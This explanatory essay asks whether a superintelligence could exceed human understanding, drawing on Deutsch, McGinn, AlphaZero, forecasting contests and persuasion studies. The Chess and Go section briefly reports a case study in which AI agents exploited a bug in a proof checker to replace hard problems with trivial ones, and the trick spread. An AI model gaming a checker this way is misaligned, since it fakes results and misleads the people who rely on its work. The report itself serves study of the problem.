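If intelligence rose gradually among our ancestors, and a species starts a civilisation soon after it becomes clever enough, then the first species to do so would be only just clever enough. In *Science AMA series*, an online question-and-answer session, Bostrom concludes that we are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", and that we filled the niche because we got there first.

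The "soon after" part is doubtful, because people with modern brains lived for hundreds of thousands of years before they took up farming. If climate or small populations held them back, natural selection had plenty of time to push them past the minimum. Even so, being past the minimum doesn't mean being near the maximum, and the factors that limited the brain have little to do with the limits of thought. A bigger head makes birth more dangerous, and the brain already uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, but neither is a problem for a data centre.

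Some sceptics agree that the human level of intelligence is not special. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), by the AI researcher Toby Walsh, describes it as one point on a spectrum that runs from cockroach through mouse to human. But Walsh concludes from this that progress has no particular reason to run away once machines pass the human level.

Differences between people also suggest that far better minds are possible. All human brains have nearly the same design, yet some people make discoveries that others never would, so larger differences in design might have much larger effects. A commenter on Econlib, an economics website, argued that just increasing the traits that already vary among people would lead well beyond the human range. For example, human intelligence varies with brain size, and ten times the usual number of neurons would be far more than any person has.

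We can't reliably estimate the intelligence of a much larger brain by extrapolating from differences among human brains. Yudkowsky gives the correlation between brain size and general intelligence as about 0.3, and one standard deviation of brain volume is roughly a tenth of the average. A brain of twice the average size would therefore be ten standard deviations above average in size. A straight-line extrapolation would put its owner three standard deviations above average in intelligence, a level about one person in 740 reaches. A brain ten times the average size would put its owner 27 standard deviations above average, far beyond the 15 in the earlier example of the AI Futures Project's bar for ASI. But the correlation comes from brains that differ by a few hundred cubic centimetres, and Yudkowsky warns that childhood nutrition and other things probably muddy it. Size alone also doesn't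 determine intelligence, since elephants have brains more than three times the size of ours and are not more intelligent than us.

Errors compound, which is a better reason to expect modest differences to matter. If a problem takes a hundred steps and one mistake ruins the result, someone who gets each step right 90% of the time will succeed about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99%, they will succeed more than once in three.

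Phil Goetz, the commenter who counted scientific advances, thinks individual ability matters much less than this implies. The world may have a thousand times as many composers as in Mozart's day, with better training, but it doesn't have a thousand Mozarts. Watson and Crick became famous for discovering the structure of DNA, but they were racing rivals all over the world, and Goetz thinks anyone with the right tools would have found it within a few months. He also reports that citation counts look almost exactly as they would if scientists mostly cited whatever others had already cited, which leaves hardly anything for quality to explain. If that is right, a good deal of apparent genius is luck and attention, and a much more able scientist might achieve only a little more.

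But Goetz's examples mainly concern fame, and discoveries that were about to happen anyway. Extra ability should matter most on problems that nobody is close to solving. On the hundred-step problem, for example, improving from 99% to 99.9% per step raises the chance of success from 37% to 90%, less than a threefold gain. On a thousand-step problem, the same improvement raises it from about one in 23,000 to more than one in three. Returns to ability diminish on any particular problem, but they needn't diminish overall as long as there are longer problems worth solving.

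Human ability varies along a single scale, so by itself this variation is evidence of a difference in degree. Differences in reliability compound over many steps, which could produce a practical difference in kind on very long problems, but only where people can't check each step as they go. If they can, the less reliable worker can redo the steps that failed.

### Chess and Go

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in history, in 2016. Programs kept improving after these wins, and the best chess engines are now far stronger than any person. If the human level were hard to exceed, progress should have slowed around that point. By analogy, AI that reaches the human level in other fields should go past it too. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) argues more generally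 that a ceiling on machines at the human level would make sense if, for every activity in which machines dominate people, there were another in which people dominate machines. That position gets harder to defend with every activity in which machines move ahead.

The best example is AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2017 and that taught itself chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone. A neural network evaluates a position by suggesting promising moves and estimating who will win. A search then explores many possible continuations of those moves and usually finds a better move than the network's first guess. The program plays against itself using the moves the search selects, and training adjusts the network to predict both those selections and the winner. The network's improved guesses make the next search better, and the cycle repeats. Genewein and colleagues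 count this as a form of recursive self-improvement, even though the program's design never changes. Because AlphaZero never studied a human game, the quality of human play did not limit how well it could play.

Every step of that process depends on features that most work lacks. The rules of chess specify exactly what each move leads to, so the program can play millions of games without leaving the computer, and the result of each game is clear. Genewein and colleagues call the lack of such feedback elsewhere "the evaluation problem". They describe a 2026 case study in which AI agents at a simulated mathematics conference had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly. Several other agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott.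 A longer or more powerful training run using that checker would have made the agents better at cheating.

Learning from human writing may also limit a system in a way that learning from games doesn't. Genewein and colleagues discuss a hypothesis from their coauthor Alexander Lerchner that models trained on human writing can recombine human concepts but can't form fundamentally new ones. They think it highly improbable that a model trained only on pre-Newtonian science could reason its way to general relativity. If Lerchner is right, an individual AI might be superhuman only in speed and memory. AlphaZero is at best a partial counterexample. It found superhuman play without human examples, but people had given it the board, the pieces and the definition of winning. A scientist has to work out the equivalents for each new subject.

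But tasks other than games also have good feedback. A computer can run a program to see whether it works, and a proof checker without bugs can verify a proof line by line. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI-built proof that the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. Chess and Go look like the easy end of a large class of tasks with good feedback. Proving theorems belongs to that class, but running a government doesn't, and deciding which theorems are worth proving mostly doesn't either.

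The precedent of chess and Go is strong evidence that, within the class, AI can go well beyond the best people, and perhaps far enough for a practical difference in kind. It can't establish an absolute difference in kind, because both games are finite.

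## Could a superintelligence understand things humans never could?

If another mind differed from ours in kind in the absolute sense, some of what it understood would be beyond us however long we worked and whatever help we had. David Deutsch, who founded the theory of quantum computing, argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that no such mind can exist. His argument has four steps:

1. Brains and computers are universal, meaning that with enough time and memory each could carry out any computation that any physical object can.
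2. People can get the extra speed and memory from tools, such as pencils, paper and computers.
3. Anything that still lay beyond us would have no explanation at all, and believing in such things is no better than believing in the supernatural.
4. People can therefore understand whatever any other mind can understand.

Deutsch expects a general AI to be a person, and he accepts that it might think faster and have more working memory than a human. But he writes that "there can be no such thing as a superhuman mind as such", in a passage that a commenter quoted under the mathematician Häggström's blog post *Scott Aaronson on AI safety* (2022).

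### Are people universal?

In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a long tape, one at a time, according to a fixed table of rules. He showed that one such machine can imitate any other if somebody writes the other machine's table on its tape. With enough tape and time, this "universal" machine can compute whatever the others can. Ordinary computers are universal too, apart from their limited memory. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch gives the chip in his washing machine as an example.

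A person with a pencil can follow Turing's rules, so people can compute at least as much as the universal machine. They can't compute more, because a brain is a physical object, and Deutsch proved that a universal computer can simulate any physical object if quantum theory is true.

The first step is therefore sound, but it doesn't establish as much as Deutsch needs. The chip in his washing machine is universal but understands nothing. A beginner's chess program and Stockfish can run on the same chip, and Stockfish will win every game. Deutsch agrees that the difference is in the program. In Sana's 2025 interview *David Deutsch*, he says general intelligence is a kind of program that nobody yet understands, even in principle. Yet he told Walker that a machine could at most be an AGI, because it can't exceed the computing abilities of a universal Turing machine. That limit doesn't support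 his conclusion, because it applies equally to the two chess programs, and programs for thinking might differ as much as they do.

Deutsch's argument therefore needs people to be universal in a second way, as "universal explainers". He thinks they are because, as he told Naval (2024) in *The Deutsch Files III*, people can reach any idea and criticise it. Evolution can change a wing only in small steps, and the animal must be able to survive after each one. An engineer can imagine a completely different aeroplane, see what is wrong with it and reject it without building any intermediate designs.

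This is a good reason to think that human thought has an enormous range, but it doesn't show that the range is unlimited. Deutsch's own wording is fairly cautious. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes a passage in which he calls it his "guess" that every AI would be a general-purpose explainer. He finds it conceivable that there are several levels of universality, and only "tentatively" assumes that there aren't. He also told Naval that nobody can prove anything about AGI without a theory of it, which would mean that nobody can yet prove that human thought is the highest level.

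### Can tools make up the difference?

Deutsch likes to quote a remark he attributes to Einstein, "My pencil and I are more clever than I." Deutsch says that if an AI is ahead only because its computer is faster, people can use a fast computer too.

A language model with 100 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, needs roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations to produce each word or part of a word. A person working by hand at one operation per second would need about 6,300 years to finish the first word. A computer does the same work in a fraction of a second, but its owner hasn't followed any of the steps.

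In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter argued that quantitative limits become qualitative ones, because a finite memory restricts which theories a person can consider. Another replied that people can create more memory whenever they need it. The two commenters seem to mean different kinds of memory. Paper gives us almost unlimited storage, but it doesn't let us think about a thousand facts at once.

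Deutsch would answer that we could add hardware to the brain. He tells Patel in the interview *David Deutsch* that if another mind had a special component that ours lacked, an artificial device could do the same job for us. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* objects that the argument is then no longer about human intelligence, because a person with such radical additions would have a different kind of intelligence.

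Deutsch also told Patel that intricate changes to an ape's neurons could probably give it a fully human mind. If rebuilding a brain counts as help, then even the gap between apes and people isn't absolute, although no ape will learn quantum mechanics any other way. Perhaps people could become able to understand anything, but that is much less surprising than the claim that they already can.

### Following rules without understanding them

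One commenter on LessWrong imagined teaching Boolean logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not", to a child in kindergarten. The child could learn the rules for manipulating the symbols. Since a computer's work comes down to operations like these, the child could then carry out any computation, given enough time and paper. But the child would have no idea what the symbols were for, and couldn't rederive a rule after forgetting it.

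Deutsch has had a similar experience with Grover's algorithm, which lets a quantum computer find one item among a million unsorted ones in under a thousand steps. An ordinary search needs about half a million on average. Deutsch told Sana that he can prove line by line that the algorithm works, but has no intuition of *why* it works. Many people are satisfied with the textbook picture of it as a series of small rotations towards the right answer, so this is hardly a limit on human understanding in general. But it shows that a person can check every step of a proof and still feel that they don't understand why the result is true.

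The fact that people are universal computers doesn't show that they can understand everything, because carrying out a computation isn't the same as understanding it. If it were, a child in kindergarten could already understand everything. One of Deutsch's defenders in the discussion says that Deutsch never equated the two. That is probably right, but then Turing's result doesn't support his claim about understanding.

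The child is a poor example of a permanent limit, though, because children grow up. The commenter thought a student in early high school could probably follow material that would mean nothing to the child, with some extra effort.

### Differences between people

Patel said that 21 to 24% of American adults scored at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, where people can't find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. Patel asked Deutsch whether the theory of universal explainers fails if these adults could never explain quantum computing.

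Deutsch accepts that severe brain damage can leave a person unable to understand some ideas. But he says a problem that affects 24% of the population must lie in mental "software", meaning what people have learned and what they want to learn. One colleague would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work. Some of Deutsch's relatives quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak when they had to emigrate. In his view, people who can't read a driving licence are in effect from another culture, and could learn quantum computing if they learned our culture first.

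Patel then brought up identical twins who grow up in different adoptive families. He put the correlation between their IQ scores at 0.8, about the same as between one person's scores on different days. Deutsch suggested that the twins might share an unmeasured trait, perhaps in their appearance, that leads adults to treat them alike when they are three or four. Patel found it odd that parents could respond so reliably to a trait that researchers couldn't find. Deutsch replied that parents take in far more about their children than they realise.

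This is a weak answer, because an unknown trait could explain almost any result. The psychologist Steven Pinker told Walker that researchers also compare identical twins with fraternal twins and adopted siblings with biological ones, and look at the genome directly. He said genes account for some of the differences between people in nearly every psychological trait we can measure.

But these studies don't refute Deutsch either. Heritability describes existing differences among people, not the most that any of them could understand after decades of good teaching. If one person needs five years to learn quantum computing and another would need five hundred, both could be universal explainers, even though only the first will live long enough to learn it.

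Häggström makes this objection sharper by saying that if universality made people safe from robots, he could never lose at chess to Magnus Carlsen. His anonymous critic replied, fairly, that Deutsch hadn't argued that universality makes anyone safe. But Deutsch did write that people and AIs will always be equal "in every important sense", and if AIs beat people every time at something that matters, the two are unequal in an important sense.

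### Cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn is the best-known defender of the opposite view, cognitive closure. In a 1989 paper, *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?*, he calls a mind "closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never let it grasp that property. A rat's mind is closed to things that a monkey can grasp, and a monkey's mind is closed to things that we can grasp.

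McGinn thinks humans can't understand what it is about the brain that produces consciousness. We learn about our experiences through introspection and about our neurons through observation, but neither method shows us both, so neither reveals the link between them. Theorizing doesn't help, he argues, because the theories we invent to explain our observations of the brain only add more physical concepts. He still believes that the link is perfectly natural and that a different kind of mind might find it simple.

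This directly answers Deutsch's third step. The astronomer Martin Rees has speculated that some aspects of reality are beyond us, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee, and Deutsch responds that we might as well go back to the myth of Persephone. But McGinn and Rees are describing a limit in us, and there is nothing supernatural about the things we can't grasp. Deutsch is right that "it's beyond us" is a bad explanation of anything in particular, since people could say it about any unsolved problem. That is a good reason to keep working on a problem, but it doesn't guarantee success.

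McGinn's argument also has a weak point, because introspection and perception aren't our only ways of forming concepts. Physicists reached the idea of curved spacetime through mathematics. The philosopher Daniel Dennett added that a monkey can't understand the questions it is unable to answer, whereas people can state the mind–body problem perfectly well.

A long record of failure wouldn't be enough to show that a problem is beyond human understanding, since mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. A superintelligence would allow a better test, because people could check its results without sharing its concepts. Similarly, a colour-blind person can check whether other people can tell red from green by labelling red and green cards on the back, shuffling them and asking others to sort them from the front.

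According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch would find it convincing evidence of general intelligence if a future GPT-8 solved quantum gravity and explained why it chose the problem and how it solved it. There would be good evidence of a practical gap between human and AI understanding if instead the theory made correct predictions and other AIs could learn it and apply it to new cases, but no physicist ever did more than copy the calculations, even after decades of patient teaching.

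Evidence of an absolute gap would also require a theory of how people form concepts, one that explained why this idea was out of reach and correctly predicted which others would be. Deutsch set a similar standard when he told Patel that anyone who calls something impossible needs to explain why, as mathematicians have for undecidable propositions. Nobody yet has such an explanation for a limit that applies to people but not to other minds.

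### Teaching AlphaZero's chess to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried a small version of the teaching test in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. They looked for chess concepts in AlphaZero that people didn't have and tried to teach them to grandmasters. The journal version is *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). Although AlphaZero learned chess without human games, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports many human chess concepts in its neural network.

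AlphaZero's network turns each position into a long list of numbers. The researchers took a line of play that AlphaZero had chosen and a worse line that it had considered. If *z* is the network's list at some point in the chosen line and *z′* is its list at the same point in the worse one, they searched for a third list *v*, made up mostly of zeros, such that

*v* · *z* ≥ *v* · *z′*

at every step they compared. (The dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results.) Such a *v* stands for something that the better plan has more of, and the researchers treated it as a candidate concept. For things that a good plan avoids, they reversed the inequality.

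They then filtered the candidates in two stages. For each concept, they took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions involving it, trained that version on some of those positions, and tested it on others to see whether it had learned the concept. This removed 97.6% of the concepts. Next, they kept only concepts that they could reconstruct more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in grandmasters' games, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

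Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each worked on three or four concepts. They first solved a set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally solved new puzzles involving the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
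| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% correct to 47%. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a sensible square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated to the same square. The advanced pawn left Black's king weak enough for White to give up the queen a few moves later and come out ahead. Each idea is familiar to strong players, but the combination surprised them. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward.

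The results are encouraging but slight. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and mention that the players may only have learned to look for stranger moves. They don't describe a control group that practised on ordinary puzzles, so warming up or an easier second set of puzzles could explain some of the gain.

The method also couldn't have found a concept that people are unable to learn, because the researchers kept only the concepts that another learner could pick up from a few examples. The five concepts on which nobody improved aren't evidence of closure either, because each grandmaster had limited time and only a handful of puzzles per concept. The experiment does show that the best players in the world can learn a concept that is new to them.

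### Practical or absolute?

Deutsch hasn't shown that human thought is universal, so a superintelligence might still be able to understand things humans never could. But there is no good evidence that it would. McGinn's argument rests on a doubtful account of where concepts come from, and nobody has yet found an idea that other minds can grasp but humans demonstrably never could.

A practical difference is much easier to defend, and it could exist even if Deutsch is right about everything. Suppose the shortest full explanation of some disease ran to ten million pages, each of them clear. At fifty pages a day, one person would need almost 550 years to read it. A thousand people could divide it up and finish in under seven months, but none of them would understand the whole, whereas a superintelligence might. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists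 the basic building blocks of symmetry, is already a mild case of this. It fills more than ten thousand journal pages by about a hundred authors, and few people, if any, have ever followed all of it.

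## How much room is there above human performance?

If people already did most important work about as well as it could be done, a mind that understood far more than they do would gain little from that understanding. Several critics of the idea of superintelligence believe something close to this, and some also think the word lacks a clear meaning.

### Is "smarter than humans" a meaningful phrase?

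Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argues in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017) that minds differ along many dimensions, so intelligence is not a single scale. He asks how anyone would rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is hopeless at most other things. Kelly expects AI to be "extra-human", meaning outside our experience without being above us.

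The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 essay co-written by the blogger Scott Alexander, answers this kind of argument with a parody. In 2017 Ben Garfinkel and colleagues wrote a mostly joking paper to prove that no machine could ever be larger than a person. Size also has several dimensions, so it is unclear whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a human, but a jumbo jet certainly is. Likewise, there may be no answer to whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but Mozart was smarter than a tree shrew. A comparison makes sense when one side is ahead on nearly every dimension, and Bostrom's "virtually all domains" requires only that.

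Kelly also argues that no single machine will be ahead on nearly every dimension. Engineers always face trade-offs, so a mind that does everything should be worse at each task than a specialist. Machines as a class can outrun and outlift us, for example, but no one machine beats an average person at every physical task. This is a good argument about a mind with fixed resources, but a data centre could hold a thousand specialised models and a program that chooses between them, and that whole system could be ahead almost everywhere. Kelly might call it a society of minds, which would make it a collective superintelligence.

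His last objection is to "thinkism", the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds back progress. Nobody can hurry a cell's metabolism, and physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations are of limited help, because they run faster than the real thing only by leaving something out, and somebody still has to check them against reality.

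Intelligence does affect how many experiments a researcher needs. Suppose one of 1,000 hypotheses is true and each experiment takes a month. A researcher who tests them one at a time would take about 42 years on average, while one whose experiments each rule out half of the remaining hypotheses would finish in ten months. A superintelligence could improve greatly on the first researcher but not on the second, because no mind could reliably find the true hypothesis in fewer than ten experiments with yes-or-no results.

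### People with tools

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more detailed case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published in April 2025 by Knight Columbia, a free-speech institute at Columbia University. They argue that power, the ability to change one's environment, matters more than intelligence, and that people get their power from technology. In a sense, they say, we are already superintelligent compared with ancestors who had much the same brains but no technology.

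Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as one more tool, so they compare it with people who are using AI, and they see no useful sense of "intelligence" in which AI alone would be ahead. Like OpenAI's definition of superintelligence, this comparison sets a very hard test for AI, because a person can always copy its answer. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that in chess the human partner can hardly do better than defer to the engine. The pair is then as good as the engine, but the person contributes nothing. If that happened in most fields, people with AI would still match AI alone, but it would be odd to say that AI had not surpassed us.

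In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they don't expect AI to far exceed human performance in most fields. They attribute our weakness at chess to our slowness, and think that few real-world tasks depend on fast calculation. For those that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, they say people can build a narrow tool for the fast part and stay in charge of the rest. In many other areas, they think trained people are already near the limit of what is possible. They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform" trained humans, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

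### Irreducible error

The limit they have in mind is *irreducible error*, the error that remains because the outcome itself is partly random. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, makes it easy to see. A forecaster gives an event a probability *p*. The score is (1 − *p*)² if the event happens and *p*² if it doesn't, so lower is better. If the event's true chance is 70%, then

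expected score = 0.7 × (1 − *p*)² + 0.3 × *p*² = 0.21 + (*p* − 0.7)².

A perfect forecaster says 70% and scores 0.21 on average. Someone who says 60% scores 0.22, and someone who knows nothing and says 50% scores 0.25. No forecaster, however intelligent, can average below 0.21, and the one who says 60% is only 0.01 away from it. Such a small lead is also hard to detect, because it would take about 340 independent questions of this kind for the perfect forecaster's expected lead to reach twice its standard error.

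However, an event's "true chance" depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose half of these 70% events really have a 95% chance and the other half a 45% chance, and a careful reader of public documents could tell which is which. That reader's expected score would be about 0.15, a gain six times as large as the one from correcting 60% to 70%. The room above human forecasters therefore depends largely on how much useful information they are missing, which nobody knows in advance.

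### Chaos and hard computations

In a chaotic system such as the weather, tiny differences at the start grow until they dominate the outcome. If errors doubled every two days, halving the error in today's measurements would add two days of useful forecast, and cutting it a thousandfold would add only twenty. The gain is smaller in the real atmosphere, because very small errors grow much faster than large ones. Meteorologists usually put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at around two weeks, and good forecasts already reach about ten days. A superintelligence could therefore add only a few days, though it might do far more to help people cope with weather it couldn't predict, for example by breeding crops that survive both drought and flood.

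Other problems are fully predictable but need too much computation. If each extra item doubles the work, a computer a million times faster can handle only twenty more items in the same time. A better method would help more than a faster computer, but most computer scientists believe that many such problems, including finding the shortest delivery route through a long list of towns, have no method that is fast in every case, although nobody has proved it. Still, existing methods usually find routes within a per cent or two of the shortest, so a delivery company would gain little from a superintelligent route planner.

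### Is the limit at the human level?

The AI Futures Project agrees that some error is irreducible, but sees no reason to think the best humans have already reached that limit. In almost every field, some genius looks unbeatable until a better one comes along. A city of a million usually has someone better than the best person in a village of a hundred, and the world has someone better still. The forecasters compare treating the current champion as the best possible to learning that the fastest human runs at 25 miles an hour and concluding that this is the speed of light.

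The history of forecasting supports the AI Futures Project. In 1980, the best forecasters anyone knew of were professional pundits. The psychologist Philip Tetlock then found a small group of "superforecasters" who were consistently more accurate. Teams of superforecasters, and better ways of combining their forecasts, later did better than individuals. At each stage, someone could have claimed that people had reached the limit. The project concedes, however, that Narayanan and Kapoor chose a good example, and that forecasting may have less room for improvement than most fields.

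Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, replied to Alexander that the two sides were talking past each other. They had never thought of human ability as a biological constant. They don't treat irreducible error as fixed either, because better polls and better training lower it, and AI can help people with both. They claim that huge amounts of computation don't give a decisive advantage in forecasting, as they do in chess, because a trained team with fairly simple tools can extract nearly all the useful information from the available data.

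This makes the prediction clearer but weakens it as an argument against superintelligence. If better data or methods can move the limit, people are near it only given today's data and methods. An AI that was better than people at finding new ones could keep moving the limit, and people would keep up only as long as they could use what it found.

### AI against the best forecasters

Until recently, the best human forecasters were clearly ahead of AI models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5 (lower is better). Both scores are far below 0.21, the expected score for correctly giving an event a 70% chance, because many of the questions were easier to predict than that. How much of the superforecasters' 0.081 is irreducible is unknown because nobody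 knows the true probabilities.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a regular contest between ten professional forecasters, chosen for their track records, and a team of the ten best bots. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the spring contest, in which the two sides had 99 questions in common on politics, economics, technology and other subjects. The professionals had three days for each question and could see each other's forecasts, but the bots could not see the professionals' forecasts. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to the actual outcome. The last column below converts that score into a more familiar form. The contest results come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

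| Contest | Bots' average score against the professionals | Bots' probability where the professionals gave 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 63% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 64% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 59% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | Just under 70% |

The summer gap is so small that chance could easily explain it (*p* = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots made the team worse, and all 274 together scored −12.08.

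Results are similar on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One of them, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on prediction-market questions, which often call for judgement about unusual events. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to compare scores on different questions, adjusting for difficulty.

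Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but some of its criticisms are fair. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* relays the complaint that if enough AI systems take the test, one will eventually pass by luck. Its *Not So Fast* points out that one question meant to test judgement asked whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, which is well suited to forecasting from a sports database.

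These criticisms apply less to the Metaculus Cup, where people and bots answer the same questions. People took the top two places in the spring of 2026. In July, Metaculus users gave a bot only a 15% chance of winning the summer cup, according to Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten). By September an AI had won the cup for the first time, as Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported. The cup has only about fifty questions, so luck plays a large part in who wins.

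So far, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has held. Some people expected it to fail by now. Khoja, in *AI and Its Consequences*, put a 60% chance on AI meaningfully outperforming most trained humans by the end of November 2026. By then, according to the Metaculus figures, the bots had caught up but not pulled ahead. But we should see a tie at this point whether AI has hit a ceiling or is on its way to surpassing humans. Alexander thinks the answer should start to become clear within a year and be decisive within two. If the bots level off here, that will be good evidence that forecasting has a low ceiling, but weak evidence about fields where outcomes are less random.

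### AI against trained persuaders

The evidence on persuasion changed quickly. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and concluded that models could be as persuasive as people, but that this depended heavily on the conditions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then tested AI against much stronger human opponents.

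Across the four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with either an AI or a person who tried to persuade them, and rated it again. They weren't told which they were talking to. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. The table gives the average change in agreement, in points, compared with a non-political chat.

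| Persuader | Number of people | Change in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Best members of the public from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI | – | About 13 |

In the coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. The coaching may have helped a little, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant. No individual persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

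The AI's advantage came from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Under those limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The number of claims predicted persuasion well across humans and AI, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

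In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the non-political chat, a conversation with the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. When participants made a new choice about donating after about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect.

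The results count against Narayanan and Kapoor's broader view that trained people are close to the limit in persuasion, at least in short text conversations with strangers. They don't refute the pair's actual prediction, which was only that AI wouldn't beat trained people at persuading others to act *against their self-interest*. Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed an earlier test in which people could give up a £20 bonus, because people often donate to charity willingly. The results also show that speed can matter in a task that doesn't look like high-speed calculation.

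The gap still doesn't look like a difference in kind. Six debaters who each wrote a sixth of every reply could roughly match the length of the AI's replies in the time one debater now takes. Hackenburg and colleagues' throttling experiment suggests that extra people could close much of the gap, though the study didn't test teams.

### Where the ceiling is higher

A task has a low ceiling if chance decides much of the result, or if people already come close to a known best answer. Noughts and crosses is an extreme example, because any careful adult can play it perfectly. Forecasting and route planning are less extreme examples. The ceiling is likely to be high where people have tried only a tiny fraction of the options and a better option could be worth far more than the current best.

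Invention fits that description. Chemists often estimate that there are up to 10^60 possible drug-like molecules, and they have recorded only a few hundred million substances of all kinds. Even if just one molecule in 10^30 were a useful drug, there would be 10^30 of them. Kelly's point about experiments still applies. Somebody has to test each candidate in living cells and then in people, so progress could be slow even where there is much room to improve. Narayanan and Kapoor's own comparison of modern people with our ancestors also suggests a high ceiling, because it shows how much more the same brains could do after enough inventions.

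Software and mathematics leave a lot of room above human performance, without the same delay. Chance plays little part in either field, and computers can check results quickly, as they can in chess and Go. This may be why AI has already produced important new mathematics. Both fields have limits too, because some problems have no fast method and some statements have no proof. But there is no reason to think people have found most of the good programs or interesting theorems.

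Strategy is somewhere in between. Generals and chief executives face so much chance that even the best possible plan will often fail. Still, a strategist only has to do better than the opponent. A grandmaster's moves are usually only slightly worse than a chess engine's, but over forty moves those small losses decide almost every game.

### Do small edges add up?

The same thing can happen with forecasts. Casinos make their money from a small advantage repeated over many bets. Someone who wins 52% of even-money bets has hardly any advantage on a single bet, but has about an 89% chance of being ahead after 1,000 independent bets of the same size, and more than a 99.99% chance after 10,000.

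AI makes it practical to profit from many small forecasting advantages. One AI forecaster answered a question for Alexander in five minutes for $8. A team of superforecasters might have needed weeks and tens of thousands of dollars to research it. A bot that is no better than a good human forecaster can therefore bet on hundreds of markets a week. The founder of one company told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. The founder didn't expect to repeat this, because his AI had already taken most of the easy money and other people's bots were competing for the rest.

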